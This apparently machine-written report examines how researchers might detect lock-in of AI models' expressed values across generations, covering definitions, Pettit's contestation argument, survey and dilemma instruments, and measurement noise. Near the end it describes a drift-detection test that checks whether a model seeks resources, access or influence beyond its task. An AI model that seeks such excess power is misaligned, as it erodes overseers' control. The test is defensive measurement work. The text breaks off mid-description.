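# Measuring whether the values of AI models persist and converge across generations

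## What lock-in of AI values would mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily answer questions about euthanasia, taxation and immigration, and a very large number of people read the answers. Some philosophers and AI researchers worry that this kind of technology could fix a society's values in place, which they call value lock-in. What would an observer see if AI models were doing that?

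Lock-in of AI values would be hard to detect from measurements taken on a single day. Suppose an observer puts one moral question to every leading model and gets the same answer from all of them. The models agree, but they might have answered differently a year earlier, or the answer might be one that nearly everybody has accepted for a century, for good reasons. Lock-in is a claim about what happens over time and when somebody objects, so the observer needs a series of measurements and some record of challenges. The observer also needs definitions, because people casually use "lock-in" to mean several different things.

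### How a model comes to express a value

An expressed value is a preference, opinion or moral judgment that appears in a model's output. The term applies whether or not the model holds that value internally.

Developers shape the values a model expresses in two stages, mostly without intending to. First they train a network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of which expresses people's opinions. The result, a base model, has no single outlook. It will continue a libertarian editorial or a socialist pamphlet in the same vein, though it produces some views more readily because the text contains more of them. In the second stage, post-training, the developer adjusts how the model answers users. Typically, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He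 and colleagues, 2025) observes that models pick up human values at both stages.

Many developers also write down how their models should behave. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. Such a rule might require a model to present several sides of a contested political question, and somebody has to decide which questions count as contested. The rules affect models largely through post-training, where they guide the people or models that grade the answers.

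A model generation is one released version of a developer's model line, such as GPT-4o or GPT-5 in OpenAI's. A new generation may be trained from scratch on newer text or get new post-training on an existing base model, and outsiders often can't tell which. Either way, the developer has made new choices about training, so when a value survives from one generation to the next, something has reproduced it. That could be similar text, similar raters, an unchanged written rule, or the old model's output in the new model's training data.

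### Persistence and convergence

Persistence means that an expressed value changes little or not at all between successive generations of one model line. Convergence means that the expressed values of different developers' models become more similar over time. One can infer little about either from a finding about the other.

The figures below are invented. In the example, a researcher repeatedly asks three successive generations of models from two developers whether voting should be compulsory. Each figure is the percentage of answers in favour.

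| Pattern | Developer A | Developer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, no convergence | 70, 70, 70 | 30, 30, 30 | 40, 40, 40 |
| Persistence (in A) and convergence | 70, 70, 70 | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 20, 0 |
| Convergence, no persistence | 80, 55, 30 | 70, 50, 30 | 10, 5, 0 |
| Neither | 70, 40, 80 | 30, 60, 20 | 40, 20, 60 |

In the top row, each developer's models keep giving that developer's own answer, perhaps because each developer has kept its own written rule. Anyone who dislikes A's answer can go to B. In the next row, B's models have switched to A's answer. This could be because B's engineers trained their model on A's output or because A's answer had the better arguments behind it, and the numbers are the same either way.

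The third row is the most likely to mislead. The two models nearly agree throughout but move together from strong support to opposition, as they might if both followed a swing in public opinion. A survey in any one year would find near-uniform models and could prompt concern about lock-in, even though the shared answer was changing quickly. In the last row, each developer revises its model for its own reasons and no trend appears.

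The second row needs a qualification, because the gap between model lines cannot close if none of them changes. Persistence and convergence can therefore occur together only if some lines stay the same while others move towards them, or if each change is small enough to pass for no change but the changes add up. Once the gap has closed, all the lines may stay the same. This lasting agreement is only a pattern in the models' answers, but it is probably what most people picture when they worry about lock-in.

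### Lock-in and justified stability

The philosopher William MacAskill explained value lock-in for general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He used the image of hot glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets, in a passage quoted in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber. The post describes several of the premises as contentious: that society is plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity.

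MacAskill's concern about AI rests on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a person can. People can copy software exactly, so AGI could in principle carry one set of values forward indefinitely. The economist Robin Hanson's review, Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, quotes his further claim that values would face much less pressure to change in a world with a single value system. If he is right, convergence can itself cause values to persist.

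Hanson doubts that durability brings stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values change a great deal. Software can last forever, and its behaviour changes too. His objection applies especially to current language models. A stored copy of GPT-4o keeps its values, but storing it does not keep those values in use once the developer has replaced GPT-4o with something else.

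The most careful definition comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, who argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve almost any set of values for millions of years. (They are arguing about feasibility and say little about how likely it is.) For them, global value lock-in happens at a particular time if two things hold:

- Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values.
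- After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value from outside it.

This definition is in terms of probability. They rejected the more familiar wording, on which lock-in means that key features of civilization are almost impossible to change, because it requires specifying who is able to make the change. That is often hard, particularly for systems built to resist certain changes. They concede that their definition does not distinguish a society that rashly freezes its current best guess from a thoughtful one that has reflected for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind, but would still do so for a good reason.

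This report defines lock-in as a state in which a value stays dominant because challenge can no longer change it. Entrenchment is the process that leads to lock-in. Justified stability is the persistence of a value that remains open to challenge and survives because the reasons for it hold up. Revisability is how readily a value changes when there is good reason to change it, and who is able to change it. The definition of lock-in refers to whether a value can be changed because the distinction between lock-in and justified stability is important for AI models over a few years of releases. Over that period, we can also identify who might be able to change a value: the developer, its raters, its customers, or a legislature.

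A model line might condemn slavery in every generation, and other developers' models might do the same. Nobody should want these answers to drift for the sake of variety. This is justified stability if the condemnation survives because the arguments for it beat the arguments against it each time somebody tries them. If models trained on the texts of an earlier century had defended slavery just as steadily, and no objection from anyone could have altered the next release, a chart of the scores would look the same.

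Stability can help keep values open to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it could be good for an institution to resist all sources of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill prefers to remove the risk of lock-in altogether if possible, and favors open-minded and exploratory values if some lock-in is coming anyway. He also acknowledges that a society may have to fix some institutions and ideas in place to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias that a central power strong enough to protect deliberation and limit competition could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. The same worry would apply to a regulator that required every developer to follow one approved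 rule on political balance, because even a good rule could fix all the models' answers in the same place.

### Why public agreement does not settle the matter

Public agreement with a value may be a weak defense for a developer accused of entrenching it, because the model may have helped produce that agreement. In ordinary politics, such agreement would count for a good deal.

Suppose that 60 people in 100 favour compulsory voting. A developer trains a model on their preferences, the model's answers lean in favour, and after some years of people consulting it the figure is 80. If the extra 20 only picked up the model's lean, they add no independent support for the policy, and a developer that trains the next generation on the new preferences counts the original 60 twice. Their support would be worth more if the model had given them good arguments they had never met, but the figure would still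 be 80. Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that, through this double counting, a feedback loop between models and users could lock in false beliefs.

Philip Pettit's republican political philosophy offers a standard that depends less on agreement. The republican tradition understands liberty as non-domination or, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "independence from arbitrary power". In its standard example, the slave of a kindly master may suffer no interference but is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will. By the same reasoning, the power that maintains a value can be objectionable even if the value is harmless.

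Pettit (2002) argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* that elections alone don't remove that kind of power. Elections help a people find policies that commonly accepted reasons would support, but they can also let through policies that those reasons don't support, either because a majority's interest prevails or because insiders covertly advance their own. The safeguard is contestation, which means that people who think a decision serves a special interest must be able to challenge it with "some prospect of success".

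He compares these challengers to newspaper editors, who have three ways of controlling what appears. They sometimes reject or amend an article. Writers anticipate their reactions and adjust beforehand. And leaving an article alone is also a form of control, which makes the editors partly responsible for it, but only if they could have stepped in.

In his later work, Pettit makes this the basis of political legitimacy. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) argues that citizens must share equally in imposing a controlling discipline on the state. He doesn't require that each of them has consented to it, or that together they command it. He adds that a legitimate state ought to establish ways for citizens to contest its laws. His earlier book *Republicanism* (1997) makes the stronger claim that every interest and idea that guides a state must be "open to challenge from every corner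 of the society" (quoted in Liggett, 2013, *Philip Pettit’s unresolved ambivalence between liberalism and communitarianism*).

A channel for complaints isn't enough if no one has to answer them. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) describes how critics of a British government bill won a victory partway through the political process, but the government used its majority in the House of Commons to force the bill through anyway and felt no pressure to answer their arguments. The thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer looks weak by that standard. Even where developers train on the clicks, adding them up is closer to voting than to editing, so a minority with a good objection can be outvoted every time.

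The argument about states applies less directly to companies, because a state has a monopoly of power over its citizens, whereas a user can switch chatbots. Pettit notes that foreign residents, who are formally free to leave, are in a sense not subject to that monopoly. The demand for contestation is therefore fairly weak while developers' models differ and switching is easy, but it grows stronger as the models converge and switching stops making a difference.

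The argument also has a weakness. Pettit's successful challenger appeals to reasons that the public shares, and Liggett objects that "shared" shifts between reasons that citizens owe one another as holders of rights and whatever the community happens to value in common. On the second reading, someone who dissents from a consensus that AI models helped to form cannot succeed. Models might also influence which considerations people regard as relevant, and then the standard for a good challenge would not be independent of the models either. Contestation therefore doesn't fully avoid the circularity, but it does draw attention to whether a person with a good objection can still get the value changed, which an opinion poll doesn't measure. Lock-in would take that power away, including from people who currently agree with the value and might later want to reconsider.

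### What a finding of lock-in has to show

Four things, each of which rules out a different and more innocent explanation:

1. The value lasts. The same expressed value has to recur across model generations, with any change small enough to ignore. Otherwise the observer may have caught a passing fashion. Several releases can fall within a year or two, so a long run of generations may still be a short stretch of time.

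2. Alternatives shrink. Rival answers have to become rarer, both among models and among the people who use them. Two developers with opposite and immovable house views would meet the first condition and fail this one.

3. A mechanism sustains it. Something identifiable has to keep reproducing the value: a written rule that every developer has copied, say, or new models learning from the output of old ones. Without a mechanism, lasting agreement could be a coincidence, or the result of separate developers responding to the same good reasons.

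4. Challenge fails to move it. This is the hardest to show. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list what has unseated past governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, rebellion from within. The rough counterparts for a model's values are a rival developer, a change of staff, a new training method, and objections from users or legislators. The challenge has to be a good one, since a model that goes on condemning slavery in the face of a bad argument for it is behaving as it should. And somebody has to have made the challenge. If models and public agree so completely that nobody objects, the observer can't yet say whether the value is locked in, and will have to put the objection to the models and their developers directly.

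## Choosing the questions and scoring the answers

To find out whether a value has lasted through three model generations, a researcher has to ask all three the same questions and score the answers by the same rule. The questions and the rule together make an instrument. Most of the instruments researchers use come from opinion polling and psychology, where people answer the questions, and it isn't obvious that they also work on language models. Some can show a change between generations that comes entirely from how the researcher asked the questions.

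### Opinion surveys

Polling organisations have already written clear questions about matters on which people disagree, and they publish the answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions by the Pew Research Center. One question is how important it is for gun owners with no children at home to tell visitors with children that there are guns in the house. The answer options are usually ordered, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all".

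A person gives one answer to such a question, but a model gives each possible answer with some probability. Santurkar and colleagues therefore read off the probability of each answer letter and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. They could then compare the model's distribution with that of the American public, or of any of 60 groups within it. Developers of commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, in which case the researcher has to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer.

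To compare two distributions they used the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one option counts as 1. With *N* options, the largest possible distance is *N* − 1. Averaged over a set of questions *Q*, their alignment score is

$$A(D_1,D_2)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

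which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible disagreement. The measure respects the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all", and some common measures would call the two models equally wrong.

GlobalOpinionQA, which Esin Durmus and colleagues built in 2023, extends the approach beyond the United States with questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. One World Values Survey question is whether free elections are an essential characteristic of democracy. In a preliminary draft, *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to four models, 300 times each in every language. They compared the distributions of answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ignores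 the order of the options.

Surveys let researchers compare a model's answers with people's on many subjects, and they are easy to repeat on each new release. But they don't show what the model writes when someone asks for help with, for example, a speech about gun law.

### What an average hides

The numbers below are invented. People and two generations of a model answer one item with four ordered options, scored 1 to 4.

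| | People | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Option 2 | 30% | 60% | 95% |
| Option 3 | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| Option 4 | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| Wasserstein distance from people | | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The distance between two columns is the sum of the gaps between their running totals, counted from the top. After the first three options, the totals are 30, 60 and 85 percent for people and 10, 70 and 95 percent for the old model. The gaps are 20, 10 and 10 points, or 0.40 in all. The new model's totals are 0, 95 and 100 percent, so its gaps from people's totals are 30, 35 and 15 points, or 0.80 in all. On the OpinionQA scale, alignment falls from 0.87 for the old model to 0.73 for the new one.

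Comparing only mean answers can hide the loss of answers at the ends of the scale. The old model's mean matches the public's exactly, and the new model's differs by only a fifth of an option. But 45% of the public chose one of the two end options, while the old model chose one 15% of the time and the new model never does. People who hold those views will no longer find them in the model's answers.

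The spread is worth reporting along with the distance, because the distance alone can't distinguish a shift in a model's opinion from a narrowing of its range. Here the standard deviation is 1.04 for people, 0.70 for the old model and 0.22 for the new one. Santurkar and colleagues found an extreme case in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 era, which gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. This kind of narrowing matters for lock-in because a finding of lock-in requires evidence, among other things, that rival answers are becoming rarer.

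Researchers often set a model's "temperature" to zero, which hides the narrowing because the model then gives its most probable answer every time. Both models in the table would always choose option 2, and the researcher would record perfect persistence.

### Moral questionnaires, dilemmas and the Political Compass

In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being." The score for each of five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity) is the average rating of its statements. Questionnaires like this group their statements according to a theory about which attitudes belong together. Their weakness is that the statements are abstract and a model can endorse all of them.

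Dilemmas force the model to choose between two outcomes. In a typical item from the Moral Machine experiment, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it carries on, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal. If it swerves into a barrier, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The model answers "Case 1" or "Case 2". From thousands of such pairs, the researcher calculates how much more likely the model is to spare one group than another on nine attributes, such as the young over the old or pedestrians over passengers. This gives exact numbers for the trade-offs, but few users will ever ask a chatbot questions like these.

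The Political Compass Test consists of 62 propositions, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Each answer carries a weight on an economic axis (left to right) or a social one (libertarian to authoritarian), and the weighted sums give the respondent's position on a map. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing many models but concedes that it reduces complex beliefs to very few dimensions. Very different sets of answers can also produce the same position, so a stable position across generations is only weak evidence that a model line has kept the same 62 opinions.

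### Conflicts and advice

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios in which a model cannot satisfy two values at once. It takes ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and pairs those that his theory treats as opposed. In the scenario that pairs power with universalism (concern for all people and for nature), for example, an upstream country plans a project, such as a dam, that would secure its dominance of the region but devastate the ecosystem downstream. The model explains in its own words what the country should do.

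A second model, GPT-4o, judges each reply. It rates from 1 to 6 how much the writer resembles a person guided by the value in question, and from −2 to +2 whether the reply attacks or defends that value. Its similarity ratings correlated with those of human raters at 0.748, about as well as the human raters' did with one another (0.760). This kind of test shows which values a model puts first, which a questionnaire can miss. The conflicts are still artificial, since each involves only two values and one turn of conversation.

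Requests for advice are closer to ordinary use. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas on topics such as arranged marriage and questioning a doctor, each ending in "What should I do?" Two judge models scored every reply from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The final score is the judges' average minus the average answer to a related World Values Survey question in the user's country, with the survey answer rescaled to the same 1-to-5 range. For the dilemma about a woman's career after marriage, the Indian survey figure is 2.08, so a reply to an Indian user that the judges score at 3.9 is 1.82 points more individualist than the Indian public.

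That figure is less reliable than it looks. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575, and some survey questions only loosely match their topics, such as the one for arranged marriage, which is about divorce. There's also no strong reason to think that a 3 from a judge means the same as a 3 on a rescaled survey. This last problem matters less when comparing generations, because the same survey figure is subtracted from every score and cancels out.

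### Whether test scores predict behaviour

Researchers could skip the more laborious instruments if questionnaire scores predicted what models do for their users. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do on 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen families. They gave the models standard tests of sexism, racism and morality, then asked them to write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and advise people on everyday dilemmas.

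The tests passed some of the checks that psychologists use. Models with high sexism scores tended to have high racism scores too (a rank correlation of 0.47), as happens with people. But test scores and behaviour were at best weakly related, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with better scores tended to behave worse. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote of a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", the sort of stereotyped praise that can count against women in hiring.

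A likely explanation is that post-training makes models cautious about blunt statements about women but not about reference letters. If so, test scores could improve steadily while behaviour stayed the same or got worse. A similar pattern already appears within model families, where larger models tended to do better on the racism test but show more bias in their recommendations. However, Jung and colleagues used only one task for each trait, and rankings of about 16 models are a rough guide, so other tasks might agree better with the tests.

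Self-reports and choices differ for values too. Zhang and colleagues gave their ten models the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which a model rates how closely it resembles a described person, such as one who wants to be rich. The ten were two models each from GPT (5.2 and 5.6 Sol), DeepSeek (V3.2 and V4-Pro), Qwen (3-Max and 3.7-Max) and Doubao (Seed-1.6 and Seed-2.0-Lite), plus Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In all ten, benevolence and tradition were higher relative to the other values in the conflict scenarios than in the questionnaire. Power and conformity were lower in nine, and universalism was lower in eight.

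The same study reports a mean correlation of 0.874 between the models' own questionnaire ratings and GPT-4o's ratings of the same responses, not between self-reports and behaviour in conflicts. This supports using GPT-4o as a judge, though less strongly if it could see the model's own rating, which the required response format included. Some of the shift between questionnaire and scenarios may also come from the questionnaire. One of its four tradition items is about being devout, which does not apply naturally to a chatbot, and a low score on that item would leave tradition plenty of room to rise in the scenarios.

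### Forced choices, wording, length and language

Many chatbots won't choose an option on the Political Compass test unless the prompt forces them to. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given models the test, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice. When they gave the test to 10 models of that time without forcing a choice, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt got GPT-3.5 to choose an option but hardly worked on GPT-4.

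Next they removed the options and had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write something, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions (19 of 62 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in the written one. No proposition showed the reverse. Such a one-sided result looks more like a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements, or of disagreeing in essays, than a set of changed opinions.

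Tiny changes in wording also changed the scores. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) on the two axes when asked how it "perceives" each proposition, and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. The gap between these scores is larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own map for 2020. A researcher who had used the first wording for an old model and the second for its successor would have reported a large move to the left.

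Labels can do the same. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reran Moral Machine questions on Llama 2 and other older models. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the choice. They also found that the earlier study they were checking had spread the attributes unevenly over the two labels. If pedestrians appear more often in Case 1, a model that tends to answer "Case 1" will seem to have a view about pedestrians. With balanced data, some of the apparent preferences disappeared. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism test.

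Answer length also matters. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested small models from five families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo). The models first chose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, with each action standing for a set of values. For instance, choosing to disclose an illness counts towards honesty and courage and against privacy. The models then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemmas, starting with the values they preferred. The values inferred from the choices correlated only weakly with those inferred from the order of the arguments, though post-training improved the match slightly. Some of the mismatch may come from the different methods used to estimate the two sets of preferences.

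The language of a test can reverse the trend it shows across model generations. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass to three generations of OpenAI models in English and Spanish. GPT-4o scored 0.90 points to the economic right of GPT-3.5 in English, but 0.43 points to its left in Spanish. GPT-5.2 was furthest left in both languages. The scores are averages over six assigned personas, five of them Argentine political types, so they aren't the models' default positions. The design also can't separate the models' behaviour from quirks of the translated test.

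There is no standard correction for language, because its effect differs between models. Jeripity Venkata compared prompts in English with prompts in the user's own language, stating the user's country in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave slightly more collectivist advice in the user's language, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave slightly more individualist advice. Both differences were about 0.14 on the five-point scale, and neither remains statistically significant after a strict correction for testing three models. In Han and Liu's draft, the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek Chat v3 clustered by language more than by model.

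### Whether there are opinions to measure

Perhaps models have no stable opinions, and an instrument only records what a particular prompt brings out. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Röttger and colleagues, who found that over ten paraphrases of the same multiple-choice prompt, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. Zhang and colleagues could also easily change the values that models expressed. When they assigned a role on one side of a conflict or the other, the expressed value shifted in the expected direction in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. When they told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to live by a single principle, that value came first every time, even if it was power or hedonism.

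Steering is weaker evidence of unstable answers than it seems. A model that argues a security official's case on request is following an instruction, and its answer without the instruction may be quite steady. The contradictions are stronger evidence, but GPT-3.5 never contradicted itself on 39 of the propositions.

Broad tendencies also persist through a good deal of rephrasing. Both models that Röttger and colleagues tested stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under every paraphrase, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues' average scores stayed there in English, Spanish and French. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* cites 2024 work by David Rozado that found models lean in the same direction on a variety of tests. When Jung and colleagues reworded whole questionnaire items, most models were about as consistent as a sample of 150 people. When Zhang and colleagues invited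 models to criticise each value in turn, all ten remained neutral or favourable towards self-direction and universalism, while stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition came out negative.

So the objection holds for some questions but not others, and a researcher can find out which by asking each question in several ways. If a model favours compulsory voting under nine phrasings out of ten in every generation, it makes sense to say that the view persists, but if the split is five to five, there is no lean that could persist. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, limited to particular models in a particular setting, and claims about a series of generations should be limited in the same way. They also thought it plausible that more thorough post-training would make later models more consistent. In that case, successive generations could look more opinionated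 only because they contradict themselves less. Most of the evidence of outright contradiction comes from small models or ones released before 2025, so researchers should repeat those tests on current models.

### Refusals and balanced answers

The Political Compass can't score a model that won't take a side. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of these "invalid" answers. In 95 percent the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, but only 6 percent were refusals. The model argued both sides in 63 percent and only one side in 22 percent. The "invalid" label therefore covers refusals, even-handed summaries and one-sided arguments with a disclaimer.

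Researchers handle refusals, hedges and misformatted answers in different ways. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distance calculation and compare refusal rates separately. If the last option is a hedge such as "neither", they place it at the mean of the other options. Levy Yeyati and colleagues drop answers that don't follow the format, as do Oh and Demberg, who lost about a fifth of Llama 2's answers that way. Each rule is defensible for measuring one model at one time, but the choice of rule can determine the result when comparing a series of releases.

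In another invented case, developer A's model supports rent control in 70 percent of its answers and developer B's in 30 percent. Both developers then adopt a neutrality policy. In the next generation, 90 percent of each model's answers set out both sides. Among the other 10 percent, A's model still supports rent control 70 percent of the time and B's 30 percent.

| How the researcher treats balanced answers | A, old and new | B, old and new | Gap, old and new |
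|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 70, 70 | 30, 30 | 40, 40 |
| Counts each as half in favour | 70, 52 | 30, 48 | 40, 4 |
| Counts them as not in favour | 70, 7 | 30, 3 | 40, 4 |

All three rows describe the same answers. The top row looks like persistence, while the middle row looks like a change in both models and almost complete convergence. In the bottom row, support for rent control has collapsed at both companies.

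The models have converged in how they treat the question. Santurkar and colleagues maintain that any response, even a refusal, encodes an opinion, and a developer that adopts neutrality on rent control has at least judged that models shouldn't take sides on it. But the models haven't come to agree about rent control, so the researcher should report how often a model takes a side separately from which side it takes. The researcher should also give the number of answers behind the second figure, because in this example it comes from a tenth of the data.

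Scorers should sort each answer as for, against, balanced, no position or refusal, based on what it argues, whatever disclaimer comes with it. They should check balanced answers a second time, since a model can be formally neutral and still present one side first and give it better arguments. Forced-choice questions are useful as a separate test of which way a model leans when it has to pick a side. Scorers shouldn't use those results to fill gaps in the main series, because users don't get those answers.

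### A mix of instruments

Survey questions should form the core of a series because they are easy to repeat and come with human answers for comparison. A couple of hundred questions on contested subjects, with ordered answer options, would be enough. Each should be asked in several paraphrases, with the options in both orders, and in at least two languages, and the full distribution of answers should be recorded.

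Requests for advice and for written pieces should cover the same subjects as the survey items, so that the researcher can check whether a change in the survey answers also appears in the replies to these requests. Those replies show what users actually receive. Such requests also partly avoid refusals; Jeripity Venkata got none in 840 replies. The same judge model should score every generation, and people should check a sample of its scores.

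The questions should include a smaller set of value conflicts, because a questionnaire in which a model endorses both security and freedom doesn't show which it would give up. Zhang and colleagues' critical prompts are also worth keeping because they give a first indication of which values a model will defend against an objection.

A researcher who wants to make a strong claim about a value should include at least one task in which the model carries out some piece of work and nobody mentions the value. For sexism, the task can be writing reference letters. Jung and colleagues' results are reason enough not to rely on the questionnaire alone.

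The Political Compass and the Moral Machine are useful mainly for comparing new models with older ones that researchers have already tested and that may no longer be available. Anyone who uses them should copy the original wording and scoring exactly, add a version with the labels or options reversed, and publish the individual answers along with the totals, so that others can check whether answers changed in ways that left the total the same.

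## Making measurements comparable across model versions

Suppose a model supports rent control in 62 percent of its answers, and three months later its successor supports it in 66 percent. The increase could reflect a change in the expressed value, or it could come from randomness, an update to the judge model, or a difference in an unrecorded setting. The same factors could also offset a real change and leave both scores at 62.

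To make measurements comparable across model versions, the researcher has to follow the same routine at every release. This means using a fixed set of questions, choosing the models, recording versions and settings, sampling each question repeatedly, measuring the noise on an unchanged model, working out the smallest change the test could detect, and storing every answer.

### Fixing the questions, the models and the settings

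Before seeing any answers, the researcher should settle the wording of the questions, their paraphrases, the scoring rule and the largest change that will count as no change. The researcher should also keep some of the questions unpublished, because anything on the web may end up in a later model's training data.

Testing for persistence requires successive generations of models from one developer, while testing for convergence requires models from several developers over the same period. Including one open-weight model, whose trained network anyone can download, also helps. The researcher can keep a copy and run it on the same machine each time. Because that model can't change, a shift in its scores means something is wrong with the measurement.

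The record of each measurement needs the exact model version, because a product name can refer to different versions over time. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. On 2 or 3 October, OpenAI switched the name "gpt-4o" from the May version of the model to the August version, and the answers shifted at the same time. A researcher who recorded only "GPT-4o" would have mixed two models in one series. The record also needs the date, the temperature, any limit on answer length, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's question), whether the model could search the web, and whether it reasoned before answering.

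Cen and colleagues used the API, the interface for programmers, because chatbots at the time limited the number of questions and tended to draw on a user's earlier chats. But most people use chatbots, which can answer differently from the same model accessed through an API. Either works for comparing versions, as long as every measurement in the series uses the same one.

### Repeated samples and the null test

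When a model's answers to the same prompt vary, a single answer is weak evidence of how it usually responds. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) report from preliminary work that a prompt needs 15 to 25 repeats to give a reliable result. Researchers can spread these repeats over paraphrases, for example by collecting four answers to each of five wordings, which also averages out some of the effect of wording.

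A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. A difference between generations has to be clearly larger than this noise to count as a change.

This test is still necessary when the temperature is set to zero. Cen and colleagues used that setting, and most of their models had no web access, yet the answers still fluctuated from day to day. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers varied a good deal, and Claude 3 Haiku's much less. The researchers could not find the cause.

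A null test can also underestimate the noise if it compares only runs from the same day. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026: Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each scored 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States, and rated 15 hypothetical reforms. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points.

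The differences between days more likely came from the order of the questions than from the news, since one more day of news can hardly change a judgment about something a president did years ago. Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions once a day, so both runs on a given day used the same order. His design can't fully separate the two explanations. A null test based only on same-day runs would have missed this part of the noise. The two samples in a null test should therefore differ in everything that will differ when the new model arrives, including the day and the order of the questions.

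In the 24 days after that first step, the differences for Claude and Gemini grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, to between 0.46 and 0.62. Answers from different models on the same day mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so these judgments usually varied more between chatbots than from week to week.

### Kaplan's instrument

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) presents the most complete version of this routine so far. It tests safety behaviour rather than political or moral opinions, but the method also applies to them.

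The basic unit is a stem, a single question about one tendency. Thirty stems, for instance, test self-interest by checking whether a model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. A second model writes six paraphrases of each stem, which gives 180 prompts. A classifier model then sorts the replies by whether they decline the extra resource, seek it or hedge. Only declining counts as "aligned", and the score is the percentage of aligned replies.

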